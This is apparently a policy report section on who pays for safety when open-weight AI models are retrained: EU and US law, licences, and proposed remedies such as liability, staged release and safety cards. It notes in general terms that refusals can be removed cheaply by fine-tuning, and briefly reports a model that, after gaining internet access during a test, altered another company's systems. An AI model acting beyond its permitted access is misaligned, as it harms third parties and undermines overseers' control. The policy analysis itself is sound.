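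*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls this a "regulatory blind spot". Deliberately removing safety training is just as cheap. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten adversarial examples for less than $0.20. Small changes can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which most of the improvements made after pretraining raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training.

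The gap may be smaller than Gomes suggests because the one-third figure is only an indicator. Under the guidelines' broader test, removing the safeguards of a very capable model could count as a significant change in systemic risk, even if it took very little computing. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the figure sound like a firm rule. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing.

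For models with systemic risk, the original provider may bear some of the responsibility for small changes. The guidelines base the one-third rule partly on the premise that a provider can't reasonably foresee the risks of such large modifications. This implies that it can foresee the risks of some smaller ones, and removing refusals with little compute is about as foreseeable as any small modification. Nobody has a comparable duty for open models without systemic risk.

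### Changing what a model is for

A builder can also become responsible because of what its product does, regardless of how much computing the builder used. The Act classes some uses, including hiring, as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

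*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. It is less clear whether the company is a provider if its staff only use an ordinary assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. A strict reading could turn many ordinary users into providers, but a company could avoid the rules under a loose reading by never calling its assistant a hiring tool.

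The original system's provider must then help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Publishers therefore have a reason to add such a statement even if they expect builders to ignore it.

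Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a supplier could make this agreement with a builder who downloads its model anonymously. Regulators have some time to explain, since the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

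### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

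Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. These companies can use it to complain when they can't get legally required information from a publisher, but they have few grounds for complaint if the publisher is exempt.

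Verification is still weak. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which points out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, including about how much computing they used. The one-third test also depends on such declarations. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this won't remove copies already downloaded.

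### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's fines don't compensate anyone. For injuries in the EU, the most relevant new law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still applies to older ones.

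A company that sells an app it built on an open model is the app's manufacturer. If a free component from a non-commercial project makes the app defective, the manufacturer can be liable but the project can't. This is the clearest rule in any of these laws for a builder that uses a base model from a university or a volunteer group.

The directive is less clear about large companies that give models away. It excludes free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it "outside the course of a commercial activity", and a product can be commercial even if it costs nothing. Moonshot publishes weights and sells access to the same models, so a court might well call the release commercial. Moonshot could reply that the directive doesn't cover information, and that a file of weights is information rather than software. If a court decided that the release was commercial, that the weights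 were software and that the base model itself was defective, the injured person could claim the full amount from either company.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market also counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, it must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee, and create or increase a danger. A small fine-tuning run could qualify if it made a model more dangerous, even though it would fall far below the one-third mark in the AI Act guidelines.

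The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes and an old, faulty engine, but training that changes all of a model's weights leaves no part unaffected. The modifier would probably have to test the original model and its own version on the same requests and show that both failed in the same way. That is a good legal reason to keep the original and run the comparison before launch.

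Under European Union law, a product remains within the manufacturer's control after sale for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A company that hosts its own model can update it at any time, so it may be liable for a defect that appears after launch. The publisher of downloadable weights usually cannot update other people's copies.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically certified psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. It doesn't compensate companies, and it excludes purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination. A hospital that lost money because criminals used an open model to attack its network would have to claim under another law.

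### State law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The closest state law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

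SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and it counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other changes to an earlier model towards its threshold. A company could therefore cross the threshold by further training someone else's base model. Composer 2 apparently didn't, since its estimated 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations are about a quarter of the threshold.

Other state laws have begun to treat open developers separately. California's 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act requires makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that many open-source operating systems have no central accounts and couldn't easily comply. Legislators then changed the text to exclude anyone whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify the software. Colorado took a similar approach.

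Like Buytaert, Slater wants duties to follow what a developer knows and controls. The principle works well for age checks, because companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which supply most people's operating systems, still have to comply. It would work less well for models, because exempting the publisher would leave duties on companies that host models but none on someone who runs the weights privately.

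Injured Americans mostly have to rely on general state law. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the injury. For a builder, reasonable care probably includes retesting the model after fine-tuning, because researchers have published evidence since 2023 that harmless training can weaken refusals. For a publisher, it might include testing before release and warning builders about known weaknesses. If a stranger deliberately removed the safeguards and committed a crime, the publisher would argue that the stranger caused the harm. Courts sometimes reject that argument when the crime was easy to foresee.

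Product liability law can hold a commercial seller liable without proof of carelessness, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A component maker is generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. A publisher that only posts weights online takes much less part in integration than one that helps a customer adapt them.

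There appears to be no American ruling on a model that one company published openly and another retrained. The closest ruling concerns Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and didn't involve open weights. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over her son's death against Character.AI and against Google, which she accused of supplying a component. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, and the parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether either company was liable.

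Such court cases may remain rare even if injuries become more common. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, and suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the damage. To prove this, a victim would usually need records that only the companies have.

### What a licence can and cannot do

Under most permissive licences, the publisher supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability. This disclaimer usually holds between the publisher and a builder. If Kimi K2.5 turned out to have a dangerous weakness, Cursor would have trouble recovering its losses from Moonshot under the public licence, though their separate commercial agreement might have different terms. The builder therefore has a financial reason to test the base model before using it.

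The disclaimer can't take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it. The Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids manufacturers from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person. In the United States the rules vary by state, but a publisher's licence with a builder wouldn't normally bind the builder's customers or a bystander.

Use restrictions are even weaker. The standard MIT licence contains none, so using an MIT-licensed model to write malware doesn't breach the licence, though it may be a crime. A publisher can add restrictions, and the European Commission lets the model keep its open-source exemption if they are proportionate and protect public safety.

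Enforcing licence terms is difficult because the publisher has to find out who downloaded the model and what they did with it. It may also be unable to rely on copyright, since courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have accepted it. A publisher that lost no money from the breach also has little to gain from suing, even if it wins.

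Permissive licences also let builders pass on their versions under different terms, which makes it legal to put a secret alignment layer on an open base. Slater points out that permission under an open-source licence generally lasts, so the original developer can't withdraw it from people who depend on the software. A publisher that discovers a serious danger in an old model therefore usually can't cancel anyone's right to use it.

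### One injury under each set of rules

Suppose a French company downloads a small open model, fine-tunes it on 5,000 harmless health questions and sells it as an advice app in 2027. The original model's answers included advice to check doses with a pharmacist. The fine-tuned version produces a confident recommendation for a dangerous dose, and a customer spends a week in hospital. In a second case, a hobbyist does the same training and uploads the result for free, and the customer runs it on her own laptop.

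| Rules | The company sold the app | The hobbyist gave the model away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, model rules | The company's training is far too small to make it a provider; the publisher may be exempt from documentation | The same |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | The company may have duties from August 2028 if the app is a medical device | Probably none |
| Product Liability Directive | The company is liable if the app is defective | Neither the hobbyist nor a non-commercial publisher is liable |
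| Negligence, if the injury happened in the United States | The company is the main target | The hobbyist is the main target |
| Licence | The company probably can't recover its costs from the publisher | The disclaimer may protect the hobbyist if the customer accepted it |

If the customer bought the app, she has a fairly good claim against the company. A commercial publisher might also have to defend itself, but it could show that the model gave cautious answers when released and that the defect appeared later.

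If she used the hobbyist's version, that same evidence would protect the publisher and leave her with no other company to pursue. Hugging Face isn't the model's provider under the AI Act. The hobbyist may be anonymous or have no money, and could argue that nobody would expect a hundred or even five thousand ordinary health questions to make a model less careful.

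## Proposed incentives and how well each fits the problem

Someone who weakens a model's safeguards and gives it away, like the hobbyist in the last example, is hard to find and often not worth suing. Most proposed remedies therefore target companies that courts and regulators can reach. Some would make developers pay for accidents, while others would require tests, hold back risky releases or fund safety work directly. A remedy for one problem often doesn't fix the others. More money for testing, for instance, doesn't stop someone from training away a model's refusals.

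Several of the American proposals are discussion drafts, which legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Dividing responsibility by control

Buytaert, writing on dri.es, defends the broadest principle, that each party should answer for what it controls. He once wanted software to have an equivalent of the FDA, the US drug regulator, but dropped the idea because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while people can put a general-purpose model to almost any use. He now compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

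For a coding agent, the product's builder would be responsible for whether the agent can delete a database without human approval, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

This mainly helps assign credit and blame, and it works best where the companies control different things. The builder is clearly responsible for permissions. Responsibility for refusals is harder to divide because both companies trained the same weights. If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, the builder controlled the training run, but the publisher may have known the model was fragile and not disclosed it. Buytaert accepts that several parties can share responsibility for one incident, but a court would still need a rule for dividing it.

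The principle offers little against deliberate removal, because a person planning a crime is already willing to break the law.

### Making developers pay for harm

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties, such as a company whose network an agent breaks into, to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm. Liability to third parties addresses the part of underfunding that would remain even if one company owned the whole model.

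Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Including operators matters for open models, because the company running the agent may be the only one that can be sued or prosecuted. The Trump administration has also backed liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

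The SAFE AI Act combines liability with direct regulation. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, describe it as a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released the draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so they would start in mid-2028 even if the bill became law in January 2027.

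Much depends on who pays after another company has retrained the model, but neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account covers this. If the original developer stayed liable, Moonshot might have to pay for an accident that Composer 2 caused, even though Cursor did about three quarters of the training. Moonshot would then have a strong reason to test how its models behave after retraining, which publishers rarely do. The word "unintended" also matters, because it plausibly covers an agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing an ordinary job, but perhaps not one that a criminal has retrained and ordered to attack.

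Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The terms first appeared in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described them as divided over how far to go. The duty would apply only to the most advanced models, so depending on where Congress drew the line, an open Chinese model a few months behind the frontier could be exempt, as could nearly every fine-tuned version of a small model.

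The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* comes closest to addressing a split between two companies, because it has separate sections on developers and deployers, the companies that put a system into use. Deployers may be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but can ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That could give builders a reason to choose a base model whose publisher a victim can sue. The word "unauthorised" is a problem for open models, because a permissive licence authorises almost any change. A builder that accidentally destroyed a model's refusals could argue that it had permission.

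The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written two model bills for American states. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) covers liability across the whole chain of companies and lists factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so they would pay even if they had been careful. The institute argues that no victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure losses on that scale.

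The earlier economic game supports making publishers bear some of the cost. Suppose the base is free, the two companies' costs are equal, and each unit of safety prevents harm worth 2.0 to outsiders. If the builder pays for all of that harm, it raises safety to 2.0 by itself, at a cost of 4.0. If the publisher pays instead, each company contributes 1.0, reaching the same level at a combined cost of 2.0.

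But the publisher in this example has no revenue. It spends 1.0 on safety and still owes compensation for any remaining harm, so it would be better off not releasing the model.

### Whether liability would end open publication

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has good reason to build the finished product itself. Publishers and builders would then stop leaving safety work to each other, but only because no open base models would remain to build on.

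An industry letter supporting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), accepts that the original developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues against prohibition because defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and because companies can lose control of closed models too. There is also an economic argument against full liability for open publishers. A publisher would pay for all the harm its model did but collect very little of the benefit to researchers, defenders and small companies, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm.

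People who would restrict release can answer that a publisher unable to pay for the expected harm is leaving strangers to bear it. This argument is strong for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, but weaker for a small model that gives poor medical advice after someone else has retrained it.

A narrower rule could allow most open publication to continue. The publisher would be liable only if it had skipped reasonable tests, including tests of retrained versions, or had hidden a weakness it knew about. A company that substantially changed the model would take on responsibility for the change, much as it can under EU product law. However, this rule would give publishers no reason to do more than a court is likely to require. The ARCH Act is narrow in a different way, since it covers only frontier developers and catastrophic harm.

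In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that the law should be changed to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for their systems' conduct. But even unlimited liability can't make a company pay more than it owns. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the developer would pay for part of the larger risk while it still had money.

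Every kind of liability is hard to enforce against foreign publishers. An American court can order a Chinese company to pay, but collecting is difficult if the company keeps few assets in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register an agent, which would make it easier to serve them with a lawsuit but wouldn't guarantee that the victim gets any money.

### Duties on companies that adapt models

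Williams and colleagues compare several ways a government could address downstream changes to models. It could regulate the companies that modify models, or require upstream developers to reduce the risks of later modification. It could also use softer tools, such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on negligence. Williams and colleagues expect duties on upstream developers to be necessary. They think direct duties on downstream developers may also be justified where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

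Their main worry about direct regulation is that downstream developers are so numerous and varied that rules could be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work. Hugging Face lists 151,448 models derived from Qwen. If inspecting each one took a working day, 100 inspectors would need about six years for that family alone.

A duty could avoid most of this by applying only to products with many users or sensitive purposes. It could require the builder to test the model before and after its own training, using the same harmful requests from the product's field, and to fix any drop in refusals. Cursor already publishes before-and-after scores for coding, so adding a comparison for misuse would be a modest step. In the experiments on small models, as few as ten examples restored refusals.

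This would put some money into safety and leave a record of whose training changed what. It wouldn't stop people who remove refusals on purpose, since they won't file the results. Duties on publishers can do a little more. A regulator could require them to test a deliberately weakened copy before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or to filter the most dangerous subjects out of the training data. Limiting which modifications people can make is practical when they train the model through a hosted service, but nearly impossible once they have downloaded the weights.

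If a rule covered only the builder, the publisher might do less safety work, although a publisher that gains nothing from such work has little of it to cut. Rules for builders are also more practical when the publisher is abroad, because a regulator that can't inspect Moonshot can still require an American or European company to test its own product before selling it.

### Releasing a model in stages

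*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. Developers would open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has a similar plan. According to SmarterX, the plan starts with monitored access through the company's servers and moves towards open weights only as the evidence supports it.

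In the early stages, the developer can see how people misuse the model, fix problems and withdraw it if necessary. Publishing the weights in the final stage removes that option, so the tests beforehand need to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals.

Some people who favour tests want the same rules for open and closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* cites Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, an outside testing company's mistake gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta's plan to publish the weights of a later version would be no reason to test that version less. Buytaert reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and supports mandatory tests for sufficiently capable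 models, whether open or closed.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, though it grants that people can sometimes undo an open model's refusals with trivial ease and that a dangerous model may be impossible to withdraw. Buytaert would allow publication by default and let a government block it only on clear evidence, including a comparison with what existing tools can already do. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model made catastrophic harm much easier, though he thought it was only a matter of time before one did.

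The two camps agree on much but disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* places it on the developer and Buytaert places it on the government, so when tests of a new model are inconclusive, as they often will be, the weights stay private under the first approach and are published under the second. Buytaert also fears that demanding rules would protect the largest laboratories from competition, because only they could afford to comply.

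Staged release fits the removal problem better than most remedies, since nobody can retrain weights they don't have. But it protects people only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The best open Chinese model is about three months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, an American laboratory that kept a frontier model's weights private for six months would delay public access to weights of that ability by about three months.

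### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Antitrust law forbids competitors from colluding, and fear of it may deter AI laboratories from testing models together or pooling resources for safety (Felstead, 2025). The laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting it in exchange for more open models.

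To earn the antitrust protection, a laboratory would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratory could work with competitors on safety and on preventing theft and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The protection would cover only antitrust claims, so a person injured by one of the open models could still sue.

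Joint work could make safety cheaper. For example, five companies could share the cost of one set of biology tests instead of each paying for its own. Builders would also get more independently evaluated base models and could plan around the release dates.

For people who would restrict release, the obvious drawback is that the plan makes laboratories publish more weights whose refusals anyone can remove. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on evaluators to approve a model on time. The institute answers that a model that fails the evaluation stays closed. That is more reassuring if the evaluators retrain the model to see what it can do without its safeguards.

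The plan does not fund safety work after release. The institute points out that competition between hosting companies pushes the price of open models towards the cost of computing. Customers benefit, but hosts probably have little left to spend on filters and monitoring.

Chinese publishers would have no obligations under this trade. The institute hopes to draw builders away from them. It cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. A steady supply of tested American models might therefore make some products safer, even without rules in China.

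### A safety card that follows the model

Most of the problem of misplaced credit comes from missing records. A safety card could be a short, standard document that each developer updates after changing a model. The entries below are for an imaginary health assistant:

| Entry | What the builder might write |
| --- | --- |
| Parent model | Name, version and a digital fingerprint of the exact file |
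| Other models used | A closed model wrote 2,000 of the training answers |
| Changes | Fine-tuned all weights on 5,000 health questions |
| Harmful medical requests answered | 3% before training, 21% after training, 4% after repair |
| Harmless medical requests refused | 5% before training, 4% after training, 7% after repair |
| Who ran the tests | The builder; an outside company repeated one test in ten |
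| Not tested | Languages other than English; use with web search |

The next company in the chain could see which scores were out of date. The card reveals little about the builder's method because it leaves out the training examples and settings. Detailed results might help attackers find weak points, so the builder could share those results privately with hosting companies and regulators.

A company with bad results has an incentive to leave them out or make them look better. One answer is to reward honest disclosure. The RISE Act, a bill from Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that professionals such as doctors make when they use AI. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes it as "transparency as the price of limited liability". According to congress.wiki, the bill doesn't override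 state-law claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation, so lying in the disclosures would be risky.

Random checks would help too. Suppose a round of misuse tests costs $50,000 and a regulator repeats the tests for one card in 20. A company that invents its results saves $50,000 and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed $1 million to make cheating unprofitable. A House draft from June 2026 would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. But the draft defines "large frontier developers" as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). Deterring a small builder would require cheaper tests or more frequent checks.

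For open models, outsiders can do some of the checking by downloading both versions and repeating the comparison. With a closed product, they can test only its answers and must trust what the company says about its parent model unless something leaks, as it did with Composer 2. A foreign publisher could ignore the scheme, but large hosting companies and model-sharing sites could refuse to list a model without a card, which would affect publishers that want Western users.

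### Paying publishers for safety

Giving the publisher of a free model a share of the builder's revenue would only partly correct the publisher's incentives, because it would be paid for the builder's work as well as its own. Paying the publisher for the safety of the base model itself would be better targeted.

In a version of the earlier game, the builder keeps the revenue of 2.0 per unit of final safety and pays the publisher s per unit of safety already in the base. If their costs are equal, the publisher contributes s/2 and the builder adds 1.0.

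| Contract | Final safety | Publisher's profit | Builder's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free base, no payment | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Publisher receives half of revenue | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Builder pays 1.0 per unit of safety in the base | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Builder pays 2.0 per unit of safety in the base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A payment of 2.0 achieves the same safety as a single owner would. But the builder earns no more profit than it did with the free base, so it would probably bargain for a payment closer to 1.0, where its profit is highest. Either way, the payment improves on both the free base and the equal revenue split.

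Real contracts would be harder to write. The companies would need a measure of safety that the publisher couldn't satisfy just by training for the test. Builders would also prefer to let someone else pay, because everyone who downloads the safer weights benefits from them.

Kimi K3's licence already requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot, and those agreements could include a term reserving part of the licence fee for safety. For illustration, if the fee were 5 percent of sales and a tenth of it went to safety, a host with $50 million in annual sales would contribute $250,000 a year. Such a contract can work across borders because a Chinese publisher has good reason to honour terms that bring it money.

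### Shared funds and insurance

Companies could instead pay into a fund for free safety tools, such as filters, test sets and repair patches. Robust Open Online Safety Tools, a non-profit backed by Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, started in February 2025 with $27 million for its first four years. In October 2023, leading AI companies and philanthropists committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for outside research. For ordinary software, FedScoop reports that the June House draft would let the US cybersecurity agency give grants to maintainers of widely used open-source projects for patching, maintenance and audits. Such grants could naturally be extended to tools for testing fine-tuned models.

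Shared tools especially help small builders, and people in any country can use them. But they don't require anyone to run the tests, and voluntary funding may run out, as it largely did for OpenSSL some years after Heartbleed.

Insurance could make safety a regular business cost. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to charge less for a well-tested product and to refuse to cover one whose maker can't name its base model. This market is young. In 2025 Armilla, which assesses AI systems, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning chatbots. The company behind AIUC-1, the certificate Cursor has earned, also links its audits to insurance.

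Insurers price risks from past claims, and there are few good records of accidents with modified models. They also care only about losses their customers would have to pay for, so insurance adds little unless the law makes companies liable. The Future of Life Institute also argues that downstream companies can't insure against a catastrophe. Nuclear power offers a partial model, since American operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves. A publisher with no income from its model would struggle to pay even a modest premium, and one in another country might not be required to buy insurance.

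### Public evaluation

A government can also do the testing itself. The June House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference. If checking a safety card cost $50,000, 100 checks would take 5 percent of one year's budget.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Bills differ on who should test models. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do it directly, while MONITOR and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations. An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract may be reluctant to fail that company's model, but government staff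 may know less about the newest systems and can come under political pressure.

Public testing helps with both money and credit, because public money pays for work that no company wants to fund and the results name the model tested. It is also one of the few remedies that need no cooperation from a foreign publisher of open weights. The American centre could test GLM-5.2 by downloading it. But a model stays available after a bad result is published, and a test of the base model is weak evidence about a product that another company has retrained.

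### Restricting the use of foreign models

A government that can't regulate a foreign publisher can still regulate the domestic companies that use its models. Buytaert cites an Axios report that American officials had considered measures that could restrict US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Such a rule could keep a poorly tested base model out of American products, and it would be easiest to enforce against large hosts and builders.

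It would do much less to stop criminals, who could still download the weights from a site abroad. It would also take useful models away from defenders, such as Hugging Face, which turned to GLM during an attack. Requiring builders to test any base, whatever its origin, would address accidental weaknesses without taking models away from defenders.

The table rates the direct effect of each remedy, assuming that someone enforces it where enforcement is possible.

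| Remedy | Removable safeguards | Underfunded safety | Misplaced credit or blame | A publisher in another country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility follows control | Little effect | Some, if law backs it | Strong, except where both companies trained the weights | Reaches local hosts and builders |
| Developer liability | Some, by discouraging risky releases | Strong, up to what the company can pay | Some, through court cases | Weak without local assets |
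| Duties on builders | Little effect on deliberate removal | Strong for finished products | Strong, if builders publish results | Works through local builders |
| Staged release | Strong until a comparable model is published | Little effect | Little effect | Weak |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Mixed: more testing, but more open weights | Some, through shared testing | Little effect | Indirect, through competition |
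| Safety card | None | Little effect | Strong, if someone checks it | Works through hosts and sharing sites |
| Payment tied to safety | Some, if it funds data filtering | Strong, if safety is measurable | Some, through contract records | Works by agreement |
| Shared funds | Little effect | Some, while the money lasts | Little effect | Tools are available anywhere |
| Insurance | Little effect | Some, where liability exists | Some, through audits | Works through local builders |
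| Public evaluation | Some, if it informs release decisions | Strong for the models tested | Strong for the models tested | Works on any downloadable model |
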